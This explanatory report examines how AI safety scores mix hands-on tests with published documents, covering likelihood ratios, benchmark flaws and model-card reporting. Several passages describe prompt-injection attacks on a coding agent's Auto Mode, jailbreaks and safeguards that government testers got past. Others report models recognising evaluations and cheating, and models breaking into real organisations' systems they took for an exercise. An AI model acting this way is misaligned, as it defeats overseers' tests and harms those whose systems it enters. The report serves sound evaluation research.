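# Combining hands-on tests and public documents in AI safety scores

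## Two kinds of evidence behind an AI safety score

An AI safety score is a number, letter or rank that sums up how safe an AI model, a product built on it, or the company that makes it is. Buyers, journalists, investors and regulators use these scores because few of them can examine the systems themselves. The people who compile the scores get their evidence in two main ways. They run the system and record what it does, or they read what the developer and others have published about it. Many do both and average the results.

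Suppose two assessors evaluate a company's chatbot in the same week. The first writes 200 harmful requests, such as for a poison recipe or a convincing phishing email, and sends them to the chatbot. A judge marks each response safe or unsafe, and 184 of them (92%) are safe. The second assessor reads only the company's safety policy and checks it against a list of 25 items, such as whether it names a person who can block a release. The policy includes 15 of them (60%).

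The two percentages measure different things. The 92% is the share of these 200 requests that the chatbot handled safely, and the 60% is the share of the checklist that the policy covers. The policy would still score 60% if the chatbot had failed all 200 requests, and the chatbot would keep answering as before if the company withdrew its policy, at least until the next update. The assessments also covered different products. One tested a single chatbot, while the policy presumably applies to everything the company sells, so every other chatbot in its range would get the same 60%.

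The test in this example is ordinary. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) runs a safety test that works the same way. It uses a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a judge labels each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the fraction labelled safe.

The first assessor gathered *test evidence*, which is what an assessor learns by running a system on chosen inputs and recording what it does. The second gathered *surface evidence*, which is what an assessor learns without running the system, from its documents, policies, metadata, published code or public record. "Surface" refers to the assessor's position outside the system, not to the quality of the evidence. A working password left in published code, for example, is surface evidence and a serious finding. Tests can also miss things. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan,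 formerly a researcher at the evaluation group METR, describes models that learn when someone is evaluating them.

Much of what looks like test evidence in public ratings comes from *reported tests*, which are tests that someone else ran and that the assessor knows only from a published account. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly use reported figures instead of running their own evaluations, partly because reading takes no computation. Suppose a magazine prints a table of chatbots and copies the 92% from the company's launch document. The figure was test evidence for whoever sent the 200 requests, but the magazine's staff have only read about the test, and they know only what the company chose to disclose about the requests and the judge. A reported test is therefore surface evidence about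 someone else's test, and a rating that relies on one should make clear whose test it was.

### How the evidence arose, and who produced it

Evidence about an AI system differs in whether someone ran the system to get it and in who produced it. First-party evidence comes from the developer, and third-party evidence comes from someone independent of the developer. Both kinds include evidence from running the system and evidence gathered without running it.

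| | The developer produced it | An independent party produced it |
|---|---|---|
| **By running the system** | A company sends its own chatbot harmful requests before launch | Outside specialists probe a model on tasks from their own field |
| **Without running it** | A company publishes an account of where its training data came from | A research group scores companies on how much they disclose |

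An assessment can be independent without including any tests of the model. OpenAI, for example, sorts its work with outside assessors into three forms, all of which could fairly be called third-party assessment. In independent evaluations, outsiders assess risk areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. In expert probing, specialists try the model directly on real tasks from their work. In methodology reviews, outsiders assess how OpenAI itself evaluates and interprets risk, which they can do without prompting the model.

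Even independent assessors often have limited access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. Assessors who have only these cannot check anything the developer keeps private. This may be changing at the largest developers. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

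Third-party evidence is not always better than the developer's own. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models to 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them wholly third-party. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance across groups more broadly and more rigorously than developers did. But only a developer can report with authority on where its training data came from, what the model cost to build, or how it treats the workers who moderate its data. Prompting the model would not settle these questions, so the only evidence on them is in the lower left cell of the table.

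The same document can also count as both first-party and third-party evidence. Twenty of the 248 sources came from developers who reported results for both their own and competitors' models. Reuel and colleagues counted these sources as first-party for the developer's own models and third-party for the competitors', which seems right, though a reader of the results table could easily miss it.

### Older versions of the distinction

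Computer security assessors made a similar distinction long before anyone scored chatbots. SP 800-53A, a handbook from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three methods for checking whether federal systems have the protections they should. Assessors can *examine* something, most often a document, by reviewing, inspecting, observing or analysing it. They can *interview* people in the organisation. They can also *test* a mechanism or activity by exercising it "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

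If an organisation is required to back up its data, an assessor can examine the contingency plan and the backup logs, interview the staff responsible, or test the backup machinery. These methods can give different results. For example, the plan may call for nightly backups and the administrator may believe they happen, while the backup fails every night.

NIST (2022) kept the three methods in the current edition of the handbook, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* (2026) uses them too, for organisations that hold Canadian government information. The Canadian guide adds the example of an organisation that fences three-quarters of its perimeter. The fence exists, but it does not protect the site because an intruder can walk in through the open quarter. A policy checklist that records only whether a protection exists would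 still award the point.

"Examine" and surface evidence only partly overlap. NIST's examples of examining include reviewing the results of past contingency exercises, which this report classes as reported tests, and watching a backup while it runs. Interviews count as surface evidence because they don't require running the system, but raters who work only from public material have no interviews to use.

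Attackers, and the security testers who imitate them, similarly distinguish passive reconnaissance, which gathers information about a target without interacting with it, from active reconnaissance, which sends the target something and studies the response. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines active scanning as probing a victim's infrastructure with network traffic, and contrasts it with methods that involve no direct interaction. It lists searching a victim's public code repositories as a separate entry. The AI version of the active scanning entry, MITRE's *Active Scanning*, describes an attacker who emails a company's service address and inspects the reply for signs that an AI agent is managing the inbox. The attacker could learn the same thing passively by reading on the company's website that it uses such an agent, if the website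 is accurate.

The passive approach can miss things, as NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* explains for computer networks. An assessor can list the machines on a network by listening to traffic, without sending any packets. But the list may omit a machine that neither sends nor receives anything while the assessor listens.

### Borderline cases

Most evidence is clearly either test evidence or surface evidence. The rest counts as test evidence if the system ran and the assessor chose the inputs, and as surface evidence otherwise.

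Reading source code without running it gives surface evidence, even when the reader is an expert. Although code is part of the system itself and a policy only describes it, a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical weights acquired in training, which the code doesn't include. An assessor who runs the code with the weights and sends the model prompts is doing testing.

Scanning tool descriptions is harder to classify, mainly because the word "scanning" also describes network scans, which send traffic and examine the response. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling other software, and it chooses among the available tools partly from short text descriptions written by the tools' makers. Attackers can hide instructions in these descriptions, so security programs search them for suspicious wording. This search gathers surface evidence, because the program does only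 what a careful human reader would do, faster. If the program then calls the tool with its own inputs and records what happens, that part is a test.

NIST's documents classify automated checks differently. The 2008 guide treats a review of a system's configuration as a passive technique, whether a person or a program carries it out. NIST (2016) counts automated checks that compare a system's actual state with its desired state as a form of testing. The difference matters little for tool descriptions, because a description is the maker's claim about the tool and may not reflect its actual state.

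Incident records are surface evidence. They concern real and often harmful behaviour, but no assessor chose the inputs, and whoever uses a record is reading an account of what happened. The counts also depend heavily on who collects them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares two collections. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages and recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. A developer may have few entries because its product is safe or because it is little known.

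Logs of real use come closest to the line between surface evidence and testing. They record what the system did with real requests, but users chose those requests and the assessor only reads the log. NIST lists log review among its passive techniques. Brundage and colleagues, listing what a company might open to an auditor, likewise class system logs as information about the system, separate from access to the system itself. Like listening to network traffic, reading logs shows only what occurred. If no user asked for a poison recipe last month, that month's logs don't show how the chatbot would have responded. This report counts logs as surface evidence, although they are much closer to behaviour than any policy is. If an assessor sends logged requests to the chatbot again, that counts as testing.

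### Model cards, leaderboards, scorecards and trust ratings

These kinds of evidence reach the public in four main forms, which differ in subject and in what they are meant to measure.

A *model card* is a document, usually written by the developer, that describes a model and reports evaluations of it. Longer versions are called system cards. Raters use cards as source material, though a card is meant to describe a model and is not strictly a rating. Brundage and colleagues note that, despite their names, model cards often discuss parts of the surrounding system and system cards often discuss the model.

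A *leaderboard* normally ranks models by their results on a common test. Even when all the evidence comes from testing, the ranking supports only a narrow claim about how the models compare under the conditions tested. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, several leading models earned a "Good" or "Very Good" rating under ordinary use, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

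A *company scorecard* grades a developer on its policies, its disclosures, and in some cases its models' test results. For example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose about their models. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Because the index measures disclosure, the fall does not show that the models became more dangerous.

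A *trust rating* is a letter or number that a rating service gives a product, such as a chatbot, an agent or a tool that agents call, to help people decide whether to use it. It amounts to the largest claim of the four, that the product does or does not deserve a user's trust. It can be based on almost any evidence, from the results of an attack to the age of the maker's account.

Evidence about a model, a product or a company does not automatically apply to the others. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* to assess one part in isolation and treat the result as a verdict on the whole. A model that fails a harmful-request test may be used in a product whose filters catch the bad answers. A company with a thorough policy may apply it carelessly to one product in ten.

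Scorecards and trust ratings usually end in a *composite score*, which is one number or grade computed from several indicators. An indicator is one item that the rating scores, such as a benchmark result or the existence of a whistleblowing policy. The simplest composite for the invented chatbot averages its two results:

(92 + 60) / 2 = 76

The 76% is the average of the share of requests that the chatbot handled safely and the share of the checklist that the policy covers, so it doesn't measure either one alone. A rival chatbot that handled 120 of the 200 requests safely, from a company whose policy covered 23 of the 25 items, would also score 76%, even though it would have given 80 unsafe answers compared with the first chatbot's 16.

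NIST recommends collecting both kinds of evidence because testing often has a narrow scope and is less likely than a document review to find weaknesses in policy. Merging the two into one score is a separate decision. A single score appeals to a buyer who must choose quickly among many products, but the buyer loses some information when the evidence is combined.

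## What a test result shows and what a published document shows

Evidence about a system's safety is useful to the extent that it would probably have come out differently if the system were unsafe. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the system is safe by its probability if the system is unsafe. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the system is safe, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is unsafe, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

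### Updating on a test and a policy

Suppose a buyer thinks a chatbot is as likely to be safe as unsafe, where "safe" means that it meets some standard the buyer has in mind. The odds are 1 to 1. There is a test that 95% of safe systems pass, but 30% of unsafe systems pass it too. (All the rates in this example are invented.) The chatbot passes, and the buyer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

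1 × (95 / 30) = 3.17

Odds of 3.17 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.17 / 4.17, or 76%.

The buyer then learns that the developer has published a safety policy. 90% of developers of safe systems publish one, as do 80% of developers of unsafe systems, so the ratio is only 90 / 80, or 1.125. The odds rise to 3.56 to 1, and the probability rises by two percentage points to 78%.

Suppose the chatbot had failed the test. Only 5% of safe systems fail, compared with 70% of unsafe ones, so the probability that the chatbot is safe drops from 50% to just under 7%. The same policy then raises it to a little over 7%. A rating that averaged 0 points for the failed test and 100 for the policy would be 50.

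| Test | Policy | Probability that the system is safe | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Published | 78% | 100 |
| Passed | None | 61% | 50 |
| Failed | Published | 7% | 50 |
| Failed | None | 3% | 0 |

The average ranks the two middle rows as equal, even though one chatbot is probably safe and the other almost certainly isn't. This is a problem even if raters only use the average to rank products, not to state a probability.

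Different weights would break the tie. For yes-or-no items, a weighted average can rank systems in the same order as the probabilities if the weights reflect how well each item separates safe systems from unsafe ones. In this example, those weights are about 82% for the test and 18% for the policy. A rater who sets weights by how important each topic seems has no particular reason to choose those weights. Even with them, the chatbot that failed the test would score 18 for its policy, compared with a probability of 7%.

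Test evidence and surface evidence can therefore be combined soundly by *updating*, which means multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. A weighted average doesn't do this, because a published policy adds the same number of points however many unsafe developers publish one, and those points can also offset a failed test.

Updating by multiplying the ratios, as the buyer did, assumes that among equally safe systems, those with a policy are no more likely to pass the test than those without. If the "policy" is mostly an account of the same test, the buyer has counted one piece of evidence twice. The rates are also hard to measure, because nobody has a large collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe. People will have to estimate them and will disagree about the estimates, but they will at least be disagreeing about a relevant question, how often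 an unsafe developer would have produced the same evidence.

### Severe and undemanding checks

Deborah Mayo (2024), a philosopher of statistics, proposes a similar standard that doesn't depend on anyone's starting odds. Mayo's *severity requirement* is that a claim, C, has support only to the extent that it has passed a test "that would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". The invented test exposes 70% of unsafe systems, so it is a fairly severe check on the claim that the chatbot is safe. Looking for a published policy exposes only the 20% of unsafe systems whose developers don't have one.

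The policy fails even the weakest version of the requirement, which appears in *Statistical science and philosophy of science* (2014). Under that version, data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the procedure would very probably have produced equally good agreement even if the claim were false. Four in five unsafe developers have a policy, so we would probably find one even if the developer were unsafe.

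Suppose instead the claim is that the company has committed in writing to giving a named person the power to block a release. Reading the policy is about as severe a check on that claim as anyone could devise, because a missing name would be obvious. Sending the chatbot 200 harmful requests would not check it at all. Much of the trouble with documents in safety scores comes from using them to support claims about behaviour, when reading them is a good check only on claims about what the company has written down.

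Passing a severe test doesn't make a claim probable, either. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes the goal of well-tested claims from that of highly probable ones. If the buyer had started with a 10% probability that the chatbot was safe, passing the same test would have raised it only to 26%. The test was equally severe in both cases, but a buyer deciding whether to install the chatbot also needs to know how probable it is that the chatbot is safe.

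Severity also depends on everything else the tester did. Mayo (2025) points out in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* that cherry-picking and repeated testing often lead people to report effects that aren't there. A developer that publishes only its best results creates the same problem.

### When a document is costly to falsify

The 80% figure for unsafe developers is based on the assumption that a policy is easy to produce regardless of how safe the product is. This is usually true of general commitments. A developer with a dangerous product can still write that it takes safety seriously, or adapt a competitor's policy in an afternoon, so whether the document exists depends mainly on whether the developer wanted one.

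Documents are better evidence when false ones are harder or riskier to publish than true ones. The law may punish false statements, an auditor may check the document against internal records before publication, or customers and investors may be able to sue over false claims. A developer whose practice doesn't match the document then has a reason to leave the statement out or fix the practice first. Suppose that under such rules only 20% of developers with unsafe systems publish the policy, while 90% of the others still do. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.125 to 4.5, making the document stronger evidence than passing the test.

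Legal liability makes a published statement more credible only if the statement is specific enough to be false. "We test our models before release" is true of a company that ran one test and ignored the result. "No model is released until the head of safety has signed the results of these six tests" can be checked, so someone could be caught lying about it. Liability may make documents less informative if lawyers respond by replacing specific statements with vague ones. The penalty must also be likely, because a large fine does little to deter a false statement that nobody outside the company could detect.

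An audit deters false claims only about the areas the auditor examines. An auditor who confirms that a policy exists and that the board approved it has not learned whether engineers follow it.

A developer has little reason to invent a failure in its own product, so a published admission of one can be good evidence even if no auditor has checked it.

### No failures in 720 attempts

A test that is severe for one claim can be undemanding for a slightly broader one. This mattered in an August 2026 case involving Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve actions. In its Auto Mode, a classifier decides which actions may go ahead.

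Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a test that the company commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The test covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and had kept the scenarios from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto Mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% succeeded.

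Anthropic began making Auto Mode the default on several plans on August 14. On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported attack success rates of 60 to 80% against Opus 5, one of the three models, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tried only three variants, five times each, and called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

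Both results can be correct. To see why, it helps to work out how much the 720 attempts could have established. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 / *n*

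For 720 attempts the bound is 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, 720 failures in a row would have been less than 5% likely.

But the 720 attempts were not independent, because they were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. An attack that fails once against a model will often fail the next nine times for the same reason. If the repeats added no information, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the bound would be 4%. The right bound for scenarios like these is between these two figures, depending on how much the outcome varies from run to run.

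Both bounds apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as the scenarios tested, just as a poll of one city's voters applies only to that city. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from, and a real attacker looks for one that works and uses it repeatedly rather than choosing at random. The 72 scenarios tested classic prompt injection, and Rehberger's attack may have belonged to a different class. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed with a commenter that it was not prompt injection in the classic sense.

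Rehberger's sample is small, but it is enough to show that the attack succeeds more than 0.4% of the time. If the true rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five tries would be less than one in a million. The exact rate is uncertain, because three successes in five tries are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%. The result also covers only an attack that one researcher chose, so it is not an estimate of how often Auto Mode fails in ordinary use.

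The commissioned test was also a poor check on how much the classifier adds, because almost every attack failed without it. In Anthropic's own figures, attacks on the same models with Auto Mode off and no approval prompts succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. One likely reason for the low success rate is that the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This made the comparison between companies fairer, because every tested model faced unfamiliar attacks, but someone trying to break into Opus 5 would develop attacks against that model.

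Other tests of Auto Mode gave different failure rates. The evaluation firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them, or 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate experiment, Auto Mode let through 11% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. Admissions like these deserve some credit, and Anthropic also states that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk. The percentages measure different things, and a rater who wanted a single failure rate for Auto Mode could choose 0%, 7% or 11%, even without considering Rehberger's result.

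Chatbots' safeguards have similar gaps. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests in spring 2026 in which the agency triggered the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok but still obtained harmful information from all four.

Testers can tighten the bounds by running more trials, but they can't always do so. Axios reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single shared connection that limits how many requests they can send. A tester who runs only 60 independent trials and sees no failures can rule out failure rates above about 5%, but only for attacks like the ones tried.

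### What safety benchmarks measure

Many scores rely on *benchmarks*, standardised tests that anyone can run on many models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) covered only predefined risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger risks that researchers already anticipated. Only two looked for problems that nobody had foreseen. A narrow benchmark can still be useful if it specifies which risks it leaves out, but only 72 of the 210 (34%) did.

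Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. On such a benchmark, a mildly rude joke and a working poison recipe each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels they used.

A failure rate is also a poor measure of harm without an estimate of how often the dangerous situation comes up. The chatbot in the earlier example answered 8% of harmful requests unsafely. If it receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, it gives 80 unsafe answers a day. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it gives eight. Yu and colleagues adjust for this frequency using real-world estimates and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in estimated risk.

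*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether one safety benchmark can stand in for another, using four benchmarks of AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, has a model judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The other three make the model act as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it follows instructions planted by an attacker, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

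R-Judge's main score turned out to reward a strategy that involves no judgement. The score, called F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In the R-Judge data 52.7% of records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time is therefore right in 52.7% of its verdicts and catches every unsafe record:

F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

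This beats five of the 21 real models with usable results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. In Mayo's terms, a high F1 here is weak support for the claim that a model recognises danger, because a program that can't recognise danger would also score high.

The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, at 0.89, but was close to the bottom on InjecAgent. On R-Judge, it identified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the benchmark measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes and gives no separate credit for refusing. An agent that tries and fails can therefore look as safe as one that declines.

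Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so one would expect some disagreement. Agreement was much better where two tests measured nearly the same thing. After an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.) The audit also includes a warning about small comparisons. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm safety seemed to trade off against recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

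If a rater reports "agent safety" from only one of these benchmarks, the choice of benchmark can move a model from the top of the table to near the bottom.

### Models that recognise tests

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognise evaluations and increasingly cheat in them. When a model detects a test, evaluators have to work out how it would act outside one.

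Some models have also made the opposite mistake. Anthropic investigated incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models took real organisations' systems to be part of an exercise and broke into them. An older model sometimes carried on even after getting evidence that it was on the open internet, while the newest one stopped once it recognised this. For the newest model, at least, whether the situation appeared to be an exercise affected what it did. It is much less certain how often this distorts ordinary safety tests.

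Test recognition mostly weakens good results, because an unsafe model has no reason to fail a test that it has detected. In the invented example, 70% of unsafe systems failed the test. Suppose half of these learn to recognise it and behave well until it is over. Unsafe systems now pass 65% of the time instead of 30%, so a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 59%, rather than 76%. A failure still lowers it to about 12%.

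Tests that look like ordinary use should help, and so should logs.

### What only documents, interviews and records can show

Prompting a model cannot establish who at the company may halt a release or where the training data came from. A chatbot might answer confidently, but the answer would come from its training data and not from any knowledge of how the company is run.

The policy contains the rule for blocking a release. An interview can establish whether the people involved know the rule, and might reveal that the executive with the power to block releases learned of the last release from the press. Meeting minutes or release records can show whether anyone has ever used that power. But if nobody has blocked a release in three years, the records may not show whether no release warranted it or the executive would be fired for trying.

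The same is true of who can access a model's weights, how a company handles reports from its staff, what happens after a serious incident, and what the company has promised to do about models it hasn't built yet. A drill could show whether a company's emergency plan works, but it would test the organisation, and an outside rater would normally know of it only from a published account.

Records can also prompt a useful test. Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code's users approved 97% of the actions they had to review. They may have been approving without reading, or nearly all of the actions may have been harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had one prompt in each session replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment showed that people miss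 dangerous commands, which the usage data could not have shown, but it could not measure how often real users click "approve".

Readers need documents to interpret test results. Nobody could tell from a score of 0 out of 720 that the scenarios were repeats, that Anthropic had never seen them, or that the attacks came from work on an older model. Those facts determine how severe the test was, and outsiders know them only because Anthropic published them.

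## How test results change meaning in model cards and leaderboards

Most readers see a safety test's results as a percentage that somebody has copied at least once from the testers' records, and each copy tends to leave out facts that determine what the percentage means. Suppose, for example, that the developer of the invented chatbot runs the harmful-request test itself.

### One result, from test run to index

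The company's safety team sends 200 harmful requests, once each, to version 2 of the chatbot, using the build finished on 3 March. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is on. Another of the company's models grades the responses and marks 184 of them safe.

The company publishes the result in its model card, and the staff of a leaderboard copy it from there. Finally, the compilers of an index that grades whole companies cite the leaderboard. (The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a real index of companies, but the one in this example is invented.)

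| | Test log | Model card | Leaderboard | Company index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | 184 of 200 safe | 92% safe | 92% | 92 out of 100 |
| **Model version** | Version 2, build of 3 March | Version 2 | Version 2 | Not given |
| **Safeguards** | Filter on | "Standard safeguards" | Not given | Not given |
| **Attempts** | One per request | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| **Grader** | Another of the company's models | "Automated grading" | Not given | Not given |
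| **Who ran the test** | The company | The company | Only a link to the card | Only the leaderboard's name |

The model card keeps much of the detail but omits the number of attempts and the identity of the grader. Suppose people later reread all 200 responses and find 20 unsafe ones, 4 of which the grader missed. The true share of safe responses is then 90%, not 92%. Readers might have been more cautious about the 92% if they had known that the company's own model did the grading.

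The leaderboard leaves out the safeguards too. The company also sells the model to other businesses without the filter, and in that form it handles only 150 of the 200 requests safely, or 75%. A business choosing a model from the leaderboard would still see 92%. In May the company retrains the chatbot and keeps the name "version 2", so the 92% describes a model that nobody can use any more.

The leaderboard also lists a rival chatbot at 88%. Its developer sent each of 200 requests five times and counted a request as safe only if all five responses were safe. Each of the 24 failed requests had one to five unsafe responses, for a total of 24 to 120 out of 1,000. With one attempt per request, the rival would have averaged between 88% and 97.6%, so it may well be the safer chatbot despite its lower rank.

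Everyone copies the number correctly, but by the time it reaches the index, the result of a test the company ran on itself appears beside an independent organisation's name. It is also presented as a score for the whole company, although the test covered one build of one product.

### What a model card would need to include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists most of what the invented card leaves out. It proposes a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard's 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. If a model did the grading, the developer should describe it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. A developer that can't safely publish a detail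 can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include the body's statement in the card.

STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy every criterion by describing a weak test thoroughly, or do badly with a strong test that the model card describes in only two sentences.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three model cards from spring 2025. They chose comparatively detailed cards because some other companies had published too little to compare. OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. No test in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro card met more than 5 of 19. None of the three cards included an example question or specified what result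 would have proved its conclusions wrong.

The o3 card also contains a result that depended heavily on the set-up. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols, so a higher score suggests more dangerous knowledge. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

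OpenAI's card was accurate and included the answer format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But anyone who copied the 59% into a table beside scores from the harder version would make o3 look more dangerous than an equally knowledgeable model tested on that version. Reed and colleagues had a similar problem when they added human scores to Gemini's results, because the only human scores available for the virology test came from the harder version and Gemini was tested on the easier one.

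### Tests before and after safeguards

Like the AgentHarm benchmark, a test run with safeguards on often can't distinguish a chatbot that refuses to help make a chemical weapon from one that doesn't know how. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, written for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should therefore test models before and after applying safeguards, and publish both results.

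The argument for testing a model without safeguards is that the safeguards may fail. An attacker may find a new jailbreak, retrain the model to stop refusing, or steal a copy that never had safeguards. A test without safeguards shows how much dangerous help the model could then give, but the developer also needs a test with them on to measure how well they work.

Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models that have since been superseded. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often the models complied.

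| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

On a leaderboard that showed only how often models comply, the last three would look similar. But o1 had about as much knowledge as GPT-4o, so its safety depended mainly on its refusals. A jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Pro could have provided less information. Bowen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation, and the mild questions are only a rough substitute for testing a model without safeguards.

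One objection is that publishing what a model can do without safeguards could show attackers which models are most worth breaking. Bowen and colleagues suggest a minimum disclosure that reduces this problem by reporting only whether the model exceeds a preset danger threshold. STREAM's independent statements could serve the same purpose. Either would still be more informative than a compliance rate alone.

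### How much of the public record can be checked

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) measures the problem beyond these single cases. It uses about 101,900 published results, contributed by 30 organisations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general abilities as well as safety.

The researchers spent most of their effort working out which results describe the same thing. One source may list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "OpenAI GPT-4", and a benchmark may have several parts and scoring rules. The researchers took results from a shared repository, matched the names, and traced each score to a specific metric and part of a benchmark. For example, a GPT-5 score of 99.4% on "MATH" was its accuracy on the advanced section of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

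They then checked whether each result came with the settings needed to rerun it, who had reported it, and whether other reports of the same score agreed. They also measured how fully each benchmark was documented, using 28 fields drawn partly from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice.

**For 98.2% of the 49,865 model and benchmark pairs in the repository, only one party had reported a score.** Readers therefore have no second figure to compare with nearly every score. The scores may still be right, and they often come from outsiders rather than developers. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. The 0.8% figure may be too low, because the repository is incomplete and could easily be missing safety tests that a developer designed, ran and described only in its own model card.

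**When several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, their scores diverged about half the time.** In 94 of 181 such cases (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a percentage scale. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. In these 94 cases, a rater's choice of source could noticeably change a model's score.

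The 181 groups don't show that half of all published scores are wrong, because they are a tiny part of the collection and may be unusual. Two different scores can also both be correct if the set-ups differed, and the matching software may have treated two benchmarks as one. Chance produces some divergence too, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. If a model's true score is 80% and two organisations each test it on a different 200 questions from the same pool, their results will differ by more than five points about one time in five.

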